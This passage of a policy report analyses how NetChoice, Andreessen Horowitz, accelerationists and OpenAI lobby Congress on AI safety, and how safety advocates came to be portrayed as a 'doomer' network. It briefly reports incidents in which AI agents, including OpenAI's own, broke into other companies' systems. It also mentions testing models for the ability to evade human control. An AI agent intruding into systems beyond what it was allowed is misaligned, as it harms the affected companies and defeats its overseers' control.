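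In its July 2026 comments to the FTC, NetChoice even wanted to move one burden the other way, from developers, who train a model, to deployers, such as a startup that builds a customer-service assistant on top of it. It said deployers should owe the public any disclosures, because the developer may not know that the assistant exists. That is sensible for misleading advertisements. But the same reasoning, that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm, also supports testing by frontier developers, since a startup can't examine how a model behaved in training.

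### China

NetChoice's 2024 testimony and its comments to NIST and the White House all warn about China. Szabo said regulation could let China overtake the United States and leave AI's future to authoritarian governments. By March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, Hedger agreed with President Trump that the competition was "an emergency".

Neither man estimated how much a safety test would slow an American company. Without an estimate, an aide can't tell whether a given rule would make the country lose its lead or only set it back a few weeks. Like Green-Lowe, safety groups also argue that nobody wins a race to build a system they can't control.

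NetChoice also wants fewer restrictions on exports. In October 2025, Hedger asked the administration to finish replacing a Biden-era rule that limited foreign sales of AI chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He argued that America wins if the rest of the world builds on its technology. ARI, by contrast, supports chip export controls as a way to slow China. Wider sales could strengthen American companies but also help Chinese ones if chips reach them through other countries, a risk Hedger did not discuss.

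### What it says about frontier risk

The 2024 hearing was about deepfakes, so NetChoice's silence in that testimony is easier to excuse than its silence in the two long comments that Hedger sent to the White House in 2025. Both comments use the phrase "existential risks", but only for what antitrust cases might do to Google's AI investments. NetChoice's *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation* (2025), a statement by a colleague of Hedger's for a May 2025 House hearing, asks for protection against "real harm, not hypothetical fears".

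The October 2025 comment went further. Hedger listed policies from Biden's revoked executive order that he thought deserved review and possibly formal withdrawal and replacement. They included:

- benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- guidelines for managing the safety of powerful models that have both civilian and military uses
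- the Energy Department's tools for evaluating models

Safety groups want more of all four. But the list also covered patents, tenant screening and public benefits, and Hedger did not specifically object to red-teaming, so the list is weak evidence that NetChoice wanted the testing to stop.

NetChoice's position shifted somewhat in 2026. On 4 June, it applauded a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte shows that the draft defined "catastrophic risk" and put frontier AI in its first title. *US Federal*, a law firm's analysis (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), lists mandatory third-party audits, reporting duties and civil penalties among the draft's provisions. A year earlier, NetChoice had attacked New York for asking developers to do less than these provisions would require.

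Hedger called the draft commendable "especially because it creates a federal standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. NetChoice seems to have decided to accept audits in exchange for preemption. That is a real concession, but it doesn't mean the group now believes the warnings. Hedger also promised to work with the sponsors on the text, so NetChoice could still ask for weaker audits. Congress has not yet tested the concession. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that a bill with outside audits was among 11 that had left committee, and that none had reached the House floor.

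NetChoice also came closer to discussing severe risks in its July comments to the FTC. It asked the agency not to treat a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks or dangerous materials as deceptive. This would protect safeguards that companies choose to build, but would not require them to build any. NetChoice still did not mention loss of control.

### The "doomer" label

NetChoice does not call safety advocates "doomers" or mention effective altruism in its main AI documents: the 2024 testimony, the NIST comment, Hedger's two White House comments, the RAISE veto letter, the May 2025 hearing statement and the July 2026 FTC comments. Staff may have used the terms elsewhere, but the group does not use them in its formal case to Congress.

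NetChoice's harshest language is about rules and documents. Hedger called the European Union's AI Act "paranoid", and a NetChoice (2024) summary called the NIST draft "unfortunately pessimistic". Some of its allies have been less restrained. Neil Chilson, for example, blamed effective altruism for the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. He and NetChoice both signed a May 2025 letter against the RAISE Act, which the R Street Institute (2025) published. The letter did not repeat his charge, and it recommended "research into AI safety and alignment" as part of a better approach.

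## What do venture capitalists and accelerationists tell Congress?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) tells Congress to punish people who use AI to cause harm and to put very few duties on the companies that develop it. It argues that heavier rules would protect large companies from competition by startups. Accelerationists, who think faster AI development is good in itself or the best way to reduce harm, oppose any slowdown. Several large technology companies also lobbied against strict safety rules in 2024, but the alliance against such rules has since partly split. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules.

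### The Little Tech agenda

The firm's founders set out their political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024. They called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They worried most about regulatory capture, in which a successful company helps to write rules that new competitors cannot meet. They promised to support politicians who backed Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it and work with those in between, regardless of party.

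That month they said on a podcast that they had been spending "a tremendous amount of time" with members of Congress from both parties. Masnick, a technology blogger who later quoted the remark, found the Little Tech label unconvincing because Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years. The firm also has money at stake, having backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME.

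The label "startup" is also flexible. a16z wrote in its recommendations for the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups and none from Big Tech. That could be true only if OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups, and both could easily pay for a compliance team.

### Regulating use

Matt Perault, who leads a16z's work on AI policy, published the firm's central argument on 27 January 2025 in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He wrote that the law has usually governed what people do with a technology. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the state prosecutes the attacker rather than regulating how hammers are made. Congress did not regulate the internet's basic protocols, but people who commit crimes online still face prosecution. Perault wanted governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil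 rights and unfair business practices, and to train prosecutors to apply them to AI. He argued that rules for developers would burden startups without making a fraudster any more liable.

NetChoice makes nearly the same argument, and the Hugging Face break-in is a problem for both versions because it had no outside culprit. Perault could reply that OpenAI was the user and that ordinary law can make it pay. That is a fair answer for a break-in, but the law can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns.

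On 4 February, Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, added the argument against a patchwork of state AI laws. He wanted Congress to govern the design, construction and performance of models, while states enforced their own laws on crime, civil rights and consumer protection. He also raised the option of a moratorium on state AI regulation, which a bipartisan House task force had discussed.

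In the first essay, Perault told lawmakers not to regulate AI development, but in the second he said only Congress should have that power. An office that followed both essays would leave development almost unregulated.

### The request for a federal law

The firm made a much more detailed request in December 2025. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asked Congress to:

- make clear that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws apply to AI, and pay for their enforcement
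- bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent, and give parents of teenagers control over settings and hours
- improve the government's understanding of catastrophic risks, for example by having a technical office test for dangerous capabilities
- make developers publish basic facts about their models, with an exemption for less powerful ones
- take the lead on model development and leave harmful use to the states
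- pay for retraining and AI education
- invest in energy, data and computing, possibly through a National AI Competitiveness Institute for startups and researchers
- fund AI research
- use AI to improve government services

The testing proposal matters most for frontier risk. The firm a16z wanted the office to examine capabilities including help with biological and nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". So it has at least mentioned loss of control to Congress, which NetChoice has not. But the roadmap does not require companies to hand over their models or specify what would happen if a model failed. The firm wanted evidence before rules, which is reasonable provided the office can get the evidence.

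The disclosure rule is very light. A developer would have to state who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. Companies already publish most of this information. The rule would not require them to disclose whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon.

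### Open models

The firm's other main concern is open models, which anyone can download, alter and run. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 28 April 2026) asks policymakers to fund open research and shared computing, give open tools a fair chance at government contracts, and keep them exempt from export restrictions. It also opposes bans on open models and liability for their developers when someone else misuses them.

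Their main evidence was about China. They cited a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in which Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. The phrase "all AI usage" overstates the finding, because OpenRouter's traffic leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The figure still shows that many developers who are free to choose among models pick Chinese ones.

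Ramaswamy and Perault also warned of "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer cannot obey. Their example was a law requiring developers to revoke licences, which open developers cannot do because open licences are permanent. They also objected to rules that apply to every developer but are harder for open ones to follow. For example, SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be traced back to it. This is a real problem, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill had it too.

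Safety advocates draw the opposite conclusion, that if a developer loses control of a model on release, the decision to release it is the last chance to prevent harm. The two a16z authors wanted duties to fall on companies that "have the power to mitigate harm". That principle, like a similar one from NetChoice, supports requiring developers to test open models before release, but not banning the models.

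### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, gave opponents of regulation their best-known argument about motives. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that Andreessen wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

The argument is based on the economist Bruce Yandle's account of alcohol bans. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and AI company heads who would gain from a protected market as the bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which he said had made the biggest banks bigger. Green-Lowe had cited the same law as a model of how safety rules might pass.

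Even if Andreessen is right about the motives, AI could still be as dangerous as the Baptists say. A rule that prevented a catastrophe would be worth having even if Google also gained from it. But his argument can be tested, because it implies that large developers will support safety bills and that small ones will bear much of the cost.

| Proposal | Developers it leaves out | Positions of large firms |
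|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Those whose models cost less than $100 million to train | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue, for its main duties | OpenAI first opposed it and now supports it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Those that spend less than $100 million on computing | NetChoice, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, asked for a veto; OpenAI now supports it |
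| FRONTIER Act, Congress, 2026 | All but the largest AI companies | OpenAI supports parts of it |

Neither prediction fits the events of 2024 and 2025 well. The bills exempted ordinary startups, and most of the largest companies that took a position opposed them.

The argument fits 2023 better. That May, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, which could well have kept out competitors. But Axios (2025) found that by March 2025, leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. If licensing was a plan to shut out rivals, the companies gave it up quickly. Perhaps they wanted to shape the rules when they expected Congress to act, and lost interest once that seemed unlikely.

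In spring 2026, Perault and Collin McCune, who leads a16z's government affairs, offered a better version of the capture argument on a16z's podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. They explained why they regard some proposals that other people consider mild as licensing. If a developer must reach a set score on a government benchmark before releasing a model, Perault said, it needs permission to release. He had similar doubts about voluntary certification that earns a company some protection from lawsuits, because a startup that could not afford the certificate would be at a disadvantage. McCune imagined the ten biggest labs writing the tests and a regulator approving them, so that a new company would have to pass tests written by its competitors.

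An exemption for small developers only partly answers this, since a growing startup would lose the exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders. But by then it would be spending $100 million or more, so it should be able to afford the testing. The more serious issue is who writes the tests. Perault suggested letting developers choose among many benchmarks, which would weaken the big labs' control but also let a company pick an easy one. Both men were open to making CAISI, the government's testing center, permanent, which ARI also wants.

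A leaked bill tested the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory again in October 2026. Anthropic had drafted federal safety legislation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that the bill would eventually cover startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and a fixed threshold like that does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. But the safety advocates, whom the theory casts as Baptists, were plainly not giving cover to Anthropic, the supposed bootlegger.

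Yandle's theory also applies to opponents of regulation. A sincere believer in faster progress can give moral cover to an investor who would profit from fewer rules.

### Accelerationists in Washington

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the AI hardware company Extropic. Early e/acc writers argued from thermodynamics that physics favors systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence helps a civilization do this, and that people should therefore speed up the growth of intelligence, including artificial intelligence. The last step doesn't follow, because even if physics favors growth, that doesn't make growth good or ensure that humans will survive it.

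Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, opens by claiming that "we are being lied to" about the harms of technology. It then argues that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will lead to deaths.

The argument that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths is serious, but its strength depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths. A one-year delay would then mean 30 million preventable deaths, or roughly 0.4 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Many safety advocates think a year of careful work could do that, while accelerationists mostly think the risk is too close to zero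 to be cut by that much.

In early 2024, accelerationists set up a Washington group, a 501(c)(4) called the Alliance for the Future. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who wrote a newsletter on AI, founded and directed it. Verdon and Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America, joined the board, and the computer scientist Perry Metzger was chairman.

In its launch manifesto, the group opposed new agencies and licensing schemes for AI. It asked lawmakers to ban harmful acts such as fraud regardless of the tools used, and to fund open-source developers. It also asked them to stop officials from using existing laws against AI companies with unpopular views, and to reject laws that would let the executive branch censor AI. The group opposed restrictions on models with both civilian and military uses, arguing that these would lead to American deaths in war.

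The group argued that AI is a process, like statistics, so an agency for AI would end up supervising the whole economy. That argument works against a law that covers all AI, but it is much weaker against one that covers only frontier models, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. The manifesto itself distinguishes methods that one engineer could write in a night from "billion-dollar models", and safety bills rely on much the same distinction.

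The Alliance for the Future promised to inform lawmakers but named no congressional office in the manifesto. Its clearest connection to Congress was Neil Siefring, a senior fellow and former senior House staffer. Its director, Brian Chau, soon became a liability. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* documented past comments that would have made many offices reluctant to meet him. By March 2026, the Alliance listed Chau as a former executive director and named no successor. Its website still called the group new, which suggests it was not very active.

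Accelerationists and a16z oppose many of the same bills for different reasons. The firm's case is mainly about competition and the cost of compliance, so a well-designed exemption could in principle satisfy the firm. Accelerationists who think delay itself kills people would still object. Andreessen makes both arguments, but his firm's policy staff mostly bring Congress the commercial one. An aide can find out which argument a visitor is making by asking whether they would accept a rule that applied only to the five biggest developers.

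### The 2024 campaign

IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign in 2024, with help from Nvidia, a16z, smaller AI startups and groups funded by the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Their interests overlapped but weren't identical, since IBM and Meta gave away open models while Nvidia sold chips to almost everyone.

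Politico reported that the campaign had already led important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by frontier AI a year earlier, now said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Representative Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, called licensing "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues doubted that advanced AI was so dangerous.

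The lobbying may have changed their minds, but Lieu's question was also fair, and safety groups had not answered it well. If the lobbying did persuade them, the effect lasted about two years before both men moved the other way. Obernolte co-sponsored an audit bill in July 2026, and Lieu proposed emergency shutdown powers after the Hugging Face attack.

### Build American AI

In late 2025 some of the same people turned to advertising. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on issue advertisements by the spring. Transformer's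 *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced the wider network's staff to the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory and the network's tactics to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign.

The main message was that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, told Axios that they would also promote AI's benefits for workers and challenge "misinformation" from "ideological groups".

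A demand for one federal standard doesn't specify how strict it should be. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have set a federal standard too. The vagueness probably helps the campaign, since voters who want strong rules and companies that want weak ones can both agree with the slogan.

### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for national requirements that included:

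- common testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents
- monitoring for misaligned behaviour, with proof that the safeguards work
- prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing
- shared measures of progress towards AI that builds its own successors

Much of this came from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal framework dated 2 June. OpenAI released it in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) noted in a commentary with the same title. By September, OpenAI had a more urgent reason to ask for federal rules, because its own agents had broken into other companies' systems. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*), so it may have wanted to look responsible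 to investors.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI also wanted the law to require alignment tests before a model is deployed. But Lehane described this requirement only as OpenAI's own practice for its Astra model. An aide should ask which account is right, because a legal requirement would come close to the licensing that a16z opposes.

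OpenAI accepted two of a16z's main demands. It wanted the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not startups, and it opposed using a safety law to restrict open models. But it wanted Congress to regulate how frontier companies develop AI, which a16z has argued against for years.

They also disagree about cyberattacks. In its roadmap, a16z claimed that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it helps attackers and defenders alike. Lehane cited Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen their systems before powerful attack tools spread. Brockman's view is more convincing because both sides can gain from the same technology at different times. A hospital that patches its software a month late is vulnerable during that month, even if it has the same tools as its attacker.

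OpenAI's position on state regulation is harder to reconcile with its president's donations. Lehane endorsed frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, backed four more California bills, and encouraged other states to adopt similar safeguards until Congress acted. Meanwhile, Brockman was helping to fund a network that campaigned against state regulation.

Six days later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. The mandate could still serve OpenAI's commercial interests, since it can afford audits more easily than most companies. But because the bill would exempt small companies, any advantage would have to come from slowing a rival of similar size.

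Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Two days later, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, another industry group, wanted the new Congress to set safety standards.

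## How did safety advocates come to be portrayed as a "doomer" network?

The portrayal began in late 2023 with journalists and academics, most of whom wanted stricter rules for technology companies. Politico reported that a funder close to effective altruism was paying for AI staff in congressional offices, and critics worried that these staff would distract Congress from bias, privacy and other present harms. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were using much of the same material to argue against new rules.

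Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction. People who describe safety advocates as one network usually make at least one of four charges:

- Shared funding: a few rich donors pay for many groups that look separate.
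- Hidden coordination: the groups plan their message together and conceal it.
- Foreign influence: governments or organisations abroad are behind some of the advocacy.
- Partisan purpose: AI safety is a cover for helping Democrats.

Each charge needs its own evidence. Two groups can have the same donor without coordinating, and someone who votes for Democrats may fear AI for reasons unrelated to elections.

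### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and at think tanks. The money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had first advertised the fellowship under its own name, for placements starting in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

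Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators who were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI bills, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning an AI licensing law, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said its fellow always worked under senior aides.

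Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so Stretton thought the fellows should not draft laws that might affect either company.

Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, worried instead that talk of extinction would draw Congress away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy. Venkatasubramanian said researchers felt they would "get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. Both also feared that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competitors, but these concerns were not arguments against regulating the industry.

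The evidence on distraction is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found no distraction effect in their experiments, but they tested members of the public, and worrying about two issues at once is easier than working on two bills at once, as a legislative assistant would have to do.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though the document also promised ideological diversity. That wording probably affected who applied, though it wasn't a test of belief.

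Zwetsloot also said he hoped Congress would one day have enough technical staff to make such fellowships unnecessary. Other organisations, including TechCongress, also pay for congressional fellows. But the Horizon fellowship seems to have had a lasting effect on who works in Washington. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation of the programme by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service.

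### Was it secret?

Within days, a newsletter from Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". This overstated the secrecy, since Horizon named its fellows on its website, which Politico had used as a source. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more careful complaint. He thought that routing the money through Horizon obscured its source, and he wanted full disclosure.

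Politico's best evidence of secrecy concerned RAND, a large think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the proposal was not final, and that its rules prevented funders from influencing its work. The email shows that one of the movement's main policy requests reached dozens of offices before the public could read it, but it is weak evidence of a plot because lobbyists routinely circulate private drafts.

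Politico returned to the subject at the end of the year in a harsher piece, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. An unnamed biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called the movement a cult, partly because some of its members went by three initials, like the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. These remarks are gossip, not evidence about AI policy. Connell also made a more serious claim, that managers at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic in order to win Open Philanthropy's money. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated the first grant.

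Some members of Congress also had doubts. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was more concerned about the AI that already sorted job applications than about a "Terminator nightmare". Representative Ted Lieu believed the advocates were sincere but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that people had also derided its pandemic work as speculative before COVID. He accepted that experts disagreed about AI and asked critics to weigh the arguments.

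In early 2024, Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists. Each had spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Critics described the lobbying as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The claim about regulation is hard to believe of the Center for AI Policy, given how strict its own bill was.

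Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that technologists who disagreed with the movement lacked the funding or organisations to answer it. That soon changed, as Politico's account of the 2024 industry campaign, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, showed.

Conservative outlets presented the story as partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation summarised the October report but called Open Philanthropy's backers "left-wing", whereas Politico had called them Silicon Valley billionaires. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reused Stretton's remarks. He had accused the AI industry of placing its people in Congress, so his remarks fit poorly in a story about an ideological movement.

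### Two letters from Congress

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST, which was setting up the AI Safety Institute. NIST had told committee staff that it planned to give research money to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The members objected to the plan and complained that outside AI safety research often lacked evidence and that secrecy shielded it from scrutiny.

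They did not name the groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous sources who said the committee was concerned about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy. One source worked on AI policy at a major technology company and was hardly neutral. The letter offers some support for the identification, because a footnote criticised a RAND report on AI and biological weapons for lacking academic peer review. NIST replied that it was looking into a competitive process and had made no decision. RAND did not respond to Politico's questions.

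The letter was about how to award grants and judge research, so it's poor evidence that Congress had turned against AI safety. Two months later, Lofgren joined a bipartisan request for an extra $10 million for the same institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

Senator Ted Cruz then made the foreign-influence charge in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person to register with the Justice Department. Cruz pointed out that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum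 and sent staff to lobby in Washington. It was also about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

His facts about the Centre's activities came largely from its own annual report, but his legal argument was muddled. He wrote that the Centre "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'" and so had to register, but the law requires the agent to register. He would have had a better case arguing that the Centre's small American branch was acting for its British parent. He also gave no evidence that the British government directed the Centre's lobbying, and the Centre's research with a government institute does not show that it did.

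In its press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, the Senate Commerce Committee announced that Cruz had urged the department to investigate. In the letter, he mostly asked for documents for his own investigation, including any communications between the department and the Centre about registration.

Cruz described AI "safety" as a concern with disinformation, bias and the environment, and did not mention effective altruism. He accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it had listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. A year earlier, Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained that this same community cared too little about such things. Cruz apparently did not see the community as entirely partisan, though, since in 2026 his committee published Encode's praise for his bill on children and chatbots.

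On 21 July 2026, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other members asked the Justice Department to investigate possible Chinese influence on opposition to American AI infrastructure. Their letter is about data centers, export controls and a network of socialist nonprofits (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). It names no AI safety group, though it is easy to mistake for another attack on them. One signer, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the emergency shutdown bill with Lieu two days later, so he evidently saw no conflict between the letter and the bill.

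### Subpoenas and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk to look for a hidden funder behind its critics. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and now a competitor, was suing to stop its conversion into a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him on that point. In August, a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had earlier worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Calvin made this public in October, saying the company had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Several other nonprofits that had criticised the conversion also received subpoenas.

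OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was paying for the criticism and whether Musk was involved. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is funding a group that supports him. OpenAI had much less reason to ask for Encode's conversations about SB 53, which was then before California's legislature. Small groups also have to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, whatever the sender intended.

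In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, targeted effective altruists in a post on X, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt found that much of their money came from a few donors, among them Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had together given more than $1 billion. She called the result a top-down movement.

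Her work is about shared funding. Sacks went further and claimed that donors had bought public opinion, citing mainly a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise official policy. The $1 billion also covered efforts to study and reduce the risk, so it can't all be counted as "propaganda money".

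Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better answer. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires talked about. He also pointed out that rich people believing in a danger is no reason to doubt it.

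### The partisan charge

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made the funding story explicitly partisan in spring 2026. In the summary of the group's *The $43 Billion Machine*, its president, Aiden Buzzetti, wrote that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. He put their political giving at more than $611 million, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats, and called for "aggressive federal preemption" and scrutiny of the fellowships. This revived the Horizon story, but the worry was now that fellows might obstruct a Republican president.

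The headline figure of $43 billion is misleading because about 86 percent of it was money that people had promised but not yet spent, and much of that depended on the eventual value of Anthropic's shares. Buzzetti also defined the network very broadly, including the Democratic donors Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, as well as the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which serve many progressive causes. By Buzzetti's own figures, Moskovitz accounted for $135 million of the political giving, or less than a quarter.

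Even if every figure is right, a donor's party is only indirect evidence of a group's purpose. Moskovitz's donations could reasonably make a Republican aide ask harder questions. But if the safety groups existed to elect Democrats, it would be odd for them to work so hard on bills with Republican sponsors.

### The administration joins in

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for slower development. The administration responded by attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump said AI would not take over the world and called the idea a hoax. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new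 AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), officials thought this view of AI would make America fall behind China. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

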